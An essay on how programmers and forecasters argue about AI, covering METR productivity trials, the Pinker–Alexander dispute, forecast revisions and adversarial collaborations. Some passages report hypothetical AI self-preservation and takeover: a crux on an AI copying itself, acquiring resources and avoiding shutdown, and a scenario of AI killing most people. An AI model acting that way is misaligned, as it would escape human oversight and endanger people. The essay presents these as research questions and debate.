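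Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent some of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. This low acceptance rate weakens Ptacek's answer about invented functions, because code can pass its tests and still not be good enough for the people who maintain a project.

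But the trial doesn't contradict most of his essay. He recommended AI for tedious code and for getting new projects started, while the trial used mature projects with more than a million lines of code on average. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, and said their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

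The trial weakened the friend's testimony far more. If 16 experienced people could work with AI for months and get even the direction of its effect wrong, one happy programmer's account is weak evidence. Ludicity's evidence is weak for the same reason, since he relied on his own lukewarm experience and his acquaintances' accounts.

### What each side did with the 19%

*AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) reports that people who liked the finding that AI slowed developers used it to mock the hype, and people who hated it called the study's method garbage. Fortune contrasted the finding with the wider claim that AI makes workers more productive, and quoted the economist Anders Humlum, who said that many real tasks "are not as easy as just typing into ChatGPT". His point is reasonable, but a study of 16 programmers working on code they knew well gives a company little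 evidence about how AI would affect other employees, such as its accountants.

Enthusiasts looked for a reason to set the result aside. Willison (2025) suggested on Hacker News that the tools take a long time to learn. More than half of the programmers had never used Cursor, and the one with over 50 hours of experience using it had got faster.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience than these programmers, and that more than 90% of his participants had already used language models. The outside experts had known how experienced the participants were and had still been far too optimistic. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which his trial couldn't test. He guessed that at least five things had slowed people down, and warned that when a result is surprising, readers may pick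 the one explanation that appeals to them.

Willison agreed on his blog that this was a shallow way to read the study, admitted that he couldn't resist doing it, and picked a different explanation, that the programmers already knew their projects too well for AI to help. This was a small but public change of mind. Rush had answered the argument with facts Willison could check, and neither man had insulted the other.

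### Why the second trial broke down

METR began another study in August 2025 with newer tools and more participants. By then many programmers had got used to agents, and in February 2026 the researchers announced that the data were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main problem was programmers who refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

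The second trial had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gave these estimates, where a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Programmers | Change in task time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also thought both estimates probably understated the gains, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that would have gained most. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

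Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, eight of them would take 55 minutes each and the other two would take six minutes each, saving her about 25% of the time overall. If she keeps the two quick tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them by hand, the researchers will measure a saving of about 8%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

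An outside analysis supports METR's explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to help a lot. If that difference is real, withholding those tasks from the experiment would hide some of AI's benefit.

However, a refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that AI makes someone faster, since people may keep a tool because it is pleasant to use. The programmers in the first trial had also thought they were faster with AI, and some said the work took less effort. One of them wanted to help with the second trial but hesitated, explaining, "I really like using AI!"

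Readers misreported the update in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, said that the estimate for the original group had hardly changed, when it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. Others missed the update at first. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes finding it months late, although the first result had been "all over the place".

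### More code, but how much more software?

Later in 2026, researchers tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers (METR 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value differ because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher might use it to make a polished dashboard for her data in an afternoon that might not matter much to her project.

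Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven people with the most extreme claims. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Looking back, respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of programmers at that time.

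Studies of company records don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI at different times. Assistants and agents both increased the amount of coding, but without a matching rise in finished software. With agents, the delay came from code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a similar result from Demirer and colleagues, who found larger gains in the number of changes programmers saved than in the number of products they released. They also found more new applications on software marketplaces, but no matching rise in their use.

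An adopter who points to how much code she writes and a refuser who points to how long he spends reviewing it may both be right, even if they're on the same team. The research allows for both claims because researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, while a typical study used five. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

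Ludicity had mentioned another possible drawback in passing, that a new way of programming might change how people develop as engineers. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when they used it to get explanations. Anthropic sells coding tools, so readers who suspect its motives have less reason to discount this finding than one that favoured its products.

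In November 2026 METR published a much more favourable result in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report covers AI research at one company, and programming is a large part of that work. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

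A sceptic who quoted METR in 2025 can't easily dismiss it now as a mouthpiece for the industry. But METR's new assessment is harder to check than its first trial. METR released the data from that trial, whereas Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the new assessment, so readers have to rely on METR's description of it.

### Studies of the argument itself

In *Hope or Hype?*, Meem, Zohra and colleagues analysed 7,223 Hacker News comments about "vibe coding", a name from February 2025 for writing software by chatting with a language model. Between February and September 2025, the share of positive comments rose from 50% to 64%, and the share of negative ones fell from 33% to 20%. The mood improved even though METR published its slowdown result, the best-known bad news about the tools, in July. But these figures can't show that anyone changed their mind,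 because the critics may have stopped commenting.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, read 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts from discussions of "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated material, usually produced in bulk. They sorted the posts by theme and found sarcasm in 155 of them, about one in six of those that fitted any theme. Because they searched for the phrase "ai slop", they mostly found people who were already annoyed, and they don't claim that programmers in general feel this way.

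The complaints were often specific. One team of six reviewers was getting 30 proposed changes a day. One programmer wrote that AI had shortened development but lengthened review, and saw no benefit. Baltes and colleagues collected these complaints in September 2025, several months before Chen and Stratton first reported that review was holding up finished software. A manager who ignored the complaints because they were sarcastic would have missed an early, accurate warning.

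In April 2026 the moderators of r/programming, a Reddit forum with 6.9 million members, banned posts about language models for a trial period of two to four weeks. Some members thought the ban was an April Fool's joke. Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content* reports that the ban covered news of new models, guides to building them and questions about whether AI would take programmers' jobs, but not technical posts about machine learning. The article explains the ban as an attempt to stop one subject from drowning out the others.

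### What moved people?

By late 2026, programmers were arguing less about whether AI coding tools work at all. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026), published in September, said that most people Shore talked to thought AI made development faster, and that the harder question was how much. In January, Willison (2026) had recommended an essay by the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who argued that programming had "changed forever" whatever happened to the AI companies. Willison also found a lot of anti-AI feeling among developers, and he thought much of it was justified. Programmers argued heatedly about Sanfilippo's essay.

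Better tools probably did the most to change people's habits. Many programmers were refusing to work without agents before METR had published any evidence that agents saved time, and while its only published trial suggested the opposite. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* also describes how Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, changed his view of the tools between October 2025 and January 2026, again before METR's update. Nobody tracked whether Ptacek persuaded his readers, but the Hacker News thread offers one hint. The commenter who had complained about polarisation had tried an older tool and found it "kind of neat-o". When told that newer ones were far better, the commenter was willing to be proved wrong, balked at the cost, and then found a free trial.

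If the tools were improving this quickly, Ludicity could have been right to doubt them in June 2025 and wrong to give the same answer a year later. Claims about what coding tools can do need a date and the name of a tool, which people on both sides often left out.

Open-source projects have had to make rules without waiting for agreement. The maintainers of the programming language Rust adopted a policy on language models in August 2026. Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) explains that the old, unpublished rule had amounted to "anything goes, as long as it's not obviously horrible", and that the new one is stricter and clearer. The project has no single leader who could impose a total ban or let everything in. Zig, another language, bans AI from code contributions, bug reports and even translated comments. But Bun, perhaps the best-known program written in Zig,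 belongs to Anthropic and relies heavily on AI (Willison, 2026). Bun's developers maintain their own modified copy of Zig, so the two groups don't have to agree.

The blogger purplesyringa, in *"AI discourse" is a joke*, thinks the dispute is about how much garbage is acceptable in return for speed, not about AI itself, since everyone knows the tools can produce garbage. This goes too far, because the 16 programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about a fact. But the view does fit the claim about mediocre code that Ludicity left unanswered. A programmer who builds prototypes and another who maintains a hospital's records could accept every number METR has published and still disagree about whether mediocre code is good enough.

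## Does a public reputation make it harder to change one's mind?

Willison gave up his first explanation of METR's slowdown result easily, but he had only just proposed it and nobody knew him for it. People who have defended a forecast for years have more to lose. Readers follow a forecaster because they think she predicts better than other people, so when a forecast fails they may doubt her too. Her opponents have kept what she wrote. If her own camp has quoted her as an authority, its members may see a concession as disloyalty.

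### Keeping score

Some people collect and grade other people's predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 entries by August 2026 and counted four of them as misses. The misses included Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by 2025. The one hit was a forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

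In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting world events, had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Most of what they had promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

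The two results differ partly because the ledger covers the loudest predictions, graded by whether they came true on time. If a chief executive promises something in six months and delivers it in 12, the prediction fails under the ledger's rule but does fairly well under Todd's. A forecaster who wants to protect her reputation can often choose the rule that makes her record look better.

Someone with a public reputation can change her mind without telling anyone. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who treat whatever AI did last month as obvious, falsely claim that nobody denied it could, and then name some other feat that would really impress them. This saves them embarrassment, but they never ask why they were wrong. Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he had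 been wrong. He also wrote that only "a particular kind of idiot" could deny what was happening, which gives people who have been denying it a reason to continue.

### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker have disagreed about AI in public for years. In June 2022 both joined an email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Pinker was more struck by such blunders than by the model's abilities, while Alexander and Scott Aaronson were more impressed by what it could do. Aaronson published an essay by Pinker on his blog, along with his own response and Pinker's reply.

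*Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (Alexander, 2019) had advised readers to treat Pinker as a "black box" that produces ideas, and to judge each idea separately without worrying about whether they respected him.

By 20 September 2026 Alexander was less detached. Annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, he wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would challenge it. He offered to debate Pinker anywhere, with money on the outcome. In a second post that day, he accused Pinker of making or sharing a series of personal attacks, such as the claim that people fear AI only because they are male.

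Pinker declined on 26 September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argued that debates are a spectator sport and reward clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one debate with an audience vote, and an opponent had opened it by calling his hair effeminate. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but he stood by his view that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous.

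On 6 October Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one so that he could read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watch him squirm, not to find the truth. He joked that he would have proposed a duel if Californian law had allowed it. He promised to answer Pinker's four arguments in order before "directly impugning your honor".

Pinker published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), on 23 November. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Four days later, Pinker was still making his case as a guest on a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

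### Whose forecasts held up?

Events have supported Alexander's view of what AI can do. He predicted in 2022 that larger models would stop making mistakes like the one about the trophies, and GPT-4 did. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow with a $1 million prize. Pinker had said of such systems in February 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but by one common measure they have. METR tracks how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before AI models usually fail at it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length was doubling about every four months.

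Alexander overstates his case a little. He wrote that at each stage Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become any more intelligent. In 2023, Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, which is a weaker claim.

Pinker holds Alexander to the predictions in *AI 2027*. He points out that *AI 2027* called 2027 the single most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. But the killings in the passage he quotes happen in mid-2030. In the scenario, AI goes from doing all the programming at an AI company to being superintelligent in 2027, so neither prediction had failed when he wrote. He does mention that its authors' median dates were later than 2027.

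A fairer test is whether AI has kept pace with the scenario so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in February that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario overestimated the speed of progress, but it was much closer to what happened than a forecast of stagnation would have been.

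Pinker also quotes Alexander as putting the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. The lower figure comes from *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), a list of his views that he published in June after someone had misread them. The higher one comes from a 2023 essay. Alexander may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering slightly different questions. Combining the two numbers into a range makes a possible revision look like vagueness, which gives people with a public p(doom) a small reason not to revise it.

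### Would a smarter machine be dangerous?

Pinker could concede every point about past forecasts and keep his main position. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that intelligence isn't a single quantity engineers can keep adding to. He also thinks such a system, however clever, can get the facts it needs about the world only by observing and experimenting.

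Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. Progress must level off eventually, but nobody has given a good reason to expect that just below human ability. He reminded Pinker that Pinker himself had written about general intelligence, the finding that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

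This answers part of Pinker's argument. If abilities rise together, "more intelligent" means something, and a system could exceed people at most things. But abilities don't rise evenly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos. Pinker's point about experiments also holds, because a machine that designs a drug in a minute may have to wait months for trial results.

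A machine can be smarter than people without harming them. Alexander and Pinker also disagree about whether it would, and no record of past forecasts can settle the question. A later commentary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), summarises their positions. Alexander thinks a machine can acquire goals its designers never intended, and that people will hand over power to it. Pinker calls numerical estimates of extinction "moods with decimal points", and thinks the machine's dependence on human-supplied chips and electricity is a form of insurance.

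The commentary is a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, who awards points to each side and accuses both of wasting their readers' time. It also makes the serious point that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. However, Robbins also reports that Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. Their proposed regulations differ too, since Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Even so, they agree on more than a reader would guess from the talk of duels and doomsday alone.

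Robbins's summary contains no example of either man withdrawing a forecast. Both made concessions about how to argue, but these didn't require them to change their views on AI. Alexander accepted Pinker's criticism of debates and was a little sorry about the podcasters and debating societies who had pestered Pinker to debate. Pinker apologised for any offence.

### Who insulted whom?

Pinker replied to the charge of name-calling that he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him "paranoid", and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But Alexander had complained about how Pinker treated "us", meaning people who worry about AI, and about posts by others that Pinker had shared. Both could be right, since Pinker could have helped spread insults against the group without ever insulting Alexander himself.

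Pinker's earlier writing about the group was harsh. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted with approval, he bluntly criticized discussions of the AI threat for ignoring every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". He then mocked the group itself, saying that parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities had "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds.

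Alexander's language was more personal. He called Pinker's public writing dishonourable and accused him of using every "dirty attack he can think of". Some of this is obviously comic, and he described Pinker's letter as reasonable and charitable. Still, Pinker would have found it awkward to concede even a small point about GPT-3 to someone who had attacked his honour in front of a large audience.

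Pinker has had calmer conversations on the same subject. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* (Hanania) presents an email discussion between him and the writer Richard Hanania, who said that talking to Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit". Hanania knew both men and had just written an article about the diminishing returns to intelligence, so his views were already close to theirs.

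### The price of admitting a mistake

Scientists also depend on their reputations. In 2015 the psychologists Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists to imagine that other researchers had tried and failed to reproduce a study's result. Some imagined that the study was their own, and others that it was someone else's. The scientists expected the failure to hurt their own reputations more than another scientist's. They also thought better of an author who admitted the mistake than of one who did not.

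Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek reported similar results in 2016 after surveying 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 researchers. People's opinion of a scientist depended more on how she looked for the truth and responded to a failed replication than on whether her original finding was correct. They also preferred a scientist with dull but solid results to one with exciting but uncertain results, although the researchers surveyed believed the exciting one would have the better career.

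These studies suggest that people overestimate how much admitting an error will hurt their reputation. But the participants were judging imaginary scientists and had no reason to want any of them to fail. Some of Pinker's readers and some of Alexander's have hoped for years to see the other man embarrassed. The comparison is also imperfect because a scientist can do careful work and still get an unlucky result. A commentator whose readers value him for being right about the future can't excuse a mistake as easily by pointing to the quality of his work.

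Researchers rarely admit in public that they were wrong. In 2016 Dana Carney, one of the psychologists behind the original study of power posing, announced that she no longer believed in the effect. Julia Rohrer and colleagues then invited other psychologists to explain publicly why they had lost confidence in one of their own findings, as long as they accepted responsibility for the problem. Their Loss-of-Confidence Project, published in 2021, collected 13 statements. They also surveyed 316 researchers and found that 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but few of those had said so publicly.

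Fear for their reputations is only one possible reason psychologists don't publish their doubts. A psychologist who has come to doubt an old paper of hers may have co-authors who still believe in it, no obvious place to publish her doubts, or more interesting work to do. The survey may also overestimate how common such doubts are, if people who had them were more likely to answer.

Alexander also differs from the scientists in the imaginary cases in having a camp to disappoint. Within a month of his reply to Pinker, he was in trouble with it for criticising a strategy known as SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", under which people stop building dangerous AI whether or not their rivals do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares his worries about AI, objected at length in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), judging much of the argument poor "by the standards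 that Scott Alexander would apply to himself". So Alexander's good reputation became a reason to criticise him more severely. But the rebuke did not suggest that he had left the camp. Mowshowitz noted that Alexander still supported a global pause, and thought the practical differences between them were smaller than they looked.

### The revised forecasts of November 2026

While Pinker was finishing his essay, several well-known forecasters announced that they had changed their minds. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

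AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is also full of narrow problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a change makes training more efficient. AI companies' own figures supported the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" over 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Patel also credits debates he had on and off his podcast.

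For a year and a half he had argued that AI models lack basic learning abilities that human workers have, and he still thinks so. But he now believes that AI can speed up AI research without those abilities, and that this research will give models those abilities. People can probably change a conclusion more easily when they can keep the argument they were known for.

Patel answered some of the many objections to his view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI every day at work and wasn't seeing what Patel described, asked whether he had a real job where he did the same. Another, Cindy Wu, argued that he had skipped the hard part, finding measures of progress that an AI can't cheat. Both criticized his new position, but neither blamed him for changing his mind. Patel called many of the objections interesting and compelling, but he and a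 colleague chose which to discuss, so they may have left out the nastier ones.

Three days earlier, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had revised its forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers in the world. The group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that all the members now thought it likely in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They had changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. If METR was right, AI was already speeding up research by as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made errors, and asked readers to point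 them out.

The group makes revision easier by doing it on a schedule, because readers who expect a new number every few months are less likely to treat a revision as a defeat. In April, they moved their forecasts earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in the dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they said their previous method had "huge weaknesses" and introduced two other methods.

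Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The headline put the admission of error ahead of the forecast. The editors may have thought the admission would make readers take the new forecast more seriously, much as Ebersole and colleagues' results would suggest.

These revisions support each other less than they seem to. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so if METR was wrong, both would be wrong for the same reason. METR's estimate was also very uncertain.

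They also all moved towards expecting earlier and more powerful AI, when that view was becoming more popular. *AI 2027* had made the AI Futures Project famous, and the project's update, whose title ends with the words "in 2027 After All", moved back towards that forecast. Todd's admission was also comfortable, because critics had accused him in March 2025 of believing company hype, and his mistake turned out to be expecting too little. The AI Futures Project probably took a greater risk before its update, when it moved its forecasts later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029, although *AI 2027* had become known for a much earlier one.

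On 27 November Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI's abilities would produce machines more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both said the gap wasn't huge and that either number justified serious planning. Someone who has said 20% can move to 30% after a bad year without having to say they've changed sides. Pinker, who has called most of the scenarios preposterous, would find it harder to soften his view slightly.

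## What has settled or narrowed such disagreements?

Erdil and Kokotajlo would find it easier to agree if each knew what evidence would change the other's mind. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to look for such evidence. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) call the project an adversarial collaboration, which usually means a study that opponents design together, agreeing beforehand what each result would show.

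### Eight weeks of polite disagreement

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in a few times when discussions became combative.

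The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. The table shows each group's median answers to this and related questions.

| Question | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
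| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups moved only slightly closer on the main question, and not always because of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, a shift that would have happened without the project. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

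This debate was more civil and better informed than most arguments about AI. Both groups could summarise the other's case accurately, so rudeness and misunderstanding can't explain why they stayed so far apart. But the study had no comparison group that argued rudely, so it can't show how much courtesy contributed, and rudeness might have made some participants leave.

The participants did learn where they disagreed. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar odds of severe harm over the next thousand years. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. Yet one participant thought that a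 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### The search for a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than any theory had. The concerned group would worry less if several more years passed without one.

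Either answer would therefore bring the groups only slightly closer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the gap between the median pair of opponents would shrink on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

An average can hide a large effect in the less likely case. In one example, a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives a certain event a 20% chance. If the event happened, her estimate would fall to 6.2%. If it didn't, her estimate would rise to 29.7%.

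Many popular subjects of argument, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, were weak cruxes, meaning that settling them would do little to change people's views. The strong cruxes differed between the groups. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and evidence of AIs seeking power. So research that answered one group's main question might not change the other group's views.

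One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. People who discount evidence from opponents may still listen when a trusted colleague changes sides.

### Scoring the forecasters

The institute had already tried to bring experts and superforecasters together in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before. The 2023 project tested his explanation by giving sceptics 80 hours with those arguments, and they still barely changed their views.

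By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One measure was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The experts had expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

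The experts' better record on AI is not clearly a good reason for the superforecasters to move towards them on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their views on long-term risk, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as the price of hydrogen, so this doesn't rule out a narrower link between foresight about AI and views on extinction. The four results about AI are too few to test for that link, especially as they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

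### Writing with the other side

Opponents can write down what they already agree on instead of trying to persuade each other. In July 2025, people from both sides of the argument over *AI 2027* attended a two-day workshop and looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and Narayanan are the Princeton computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, and their co-authors included Kokotajlo and Lifland from *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, who belonged to neither team, brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft.

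The text lists 11 points on which the participants agreed. They all thought AI would be at least as important as the internet. They thought it might soon match the best humans on most existing tests, but might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. On policy, they agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that current AIs should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI.

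The most useful part may be their definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed such a system within ten years, but they didn't expect that to happen. So part of what had looked like a philosophical disagreement was about timing, which events can settle.

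Kapoor and Narayanan had written a section in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint text didn't require one, because each team kept its expectations about the distant future and signed only what it already believed.

Opponents can also agree and all be wrong. The authors predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AIs in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. The policy proposals should last longer, because the authors chose ones that made sense under either forecast.

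### A bug worth nine months

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which was long and harsher than the joint text. The physicist had read the code behind one of the scenario's forecasts, which estimated when AI would be able to do any coding task better, faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. "Not to mince words, I think it's pretty bad," titotal wrote.

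The model extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. It started from tasks that take a person 15 minutes and assumed that this length would double in 4.5 months. In one version, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the second took 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The total time for any number of doublings can never exceed a fixed limit:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

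The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length after 45 months, whatever task length it starts from. A Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the full simulation still gave a median date of 2035. titotal thought such a strange curve needed strong evidence, and found none.

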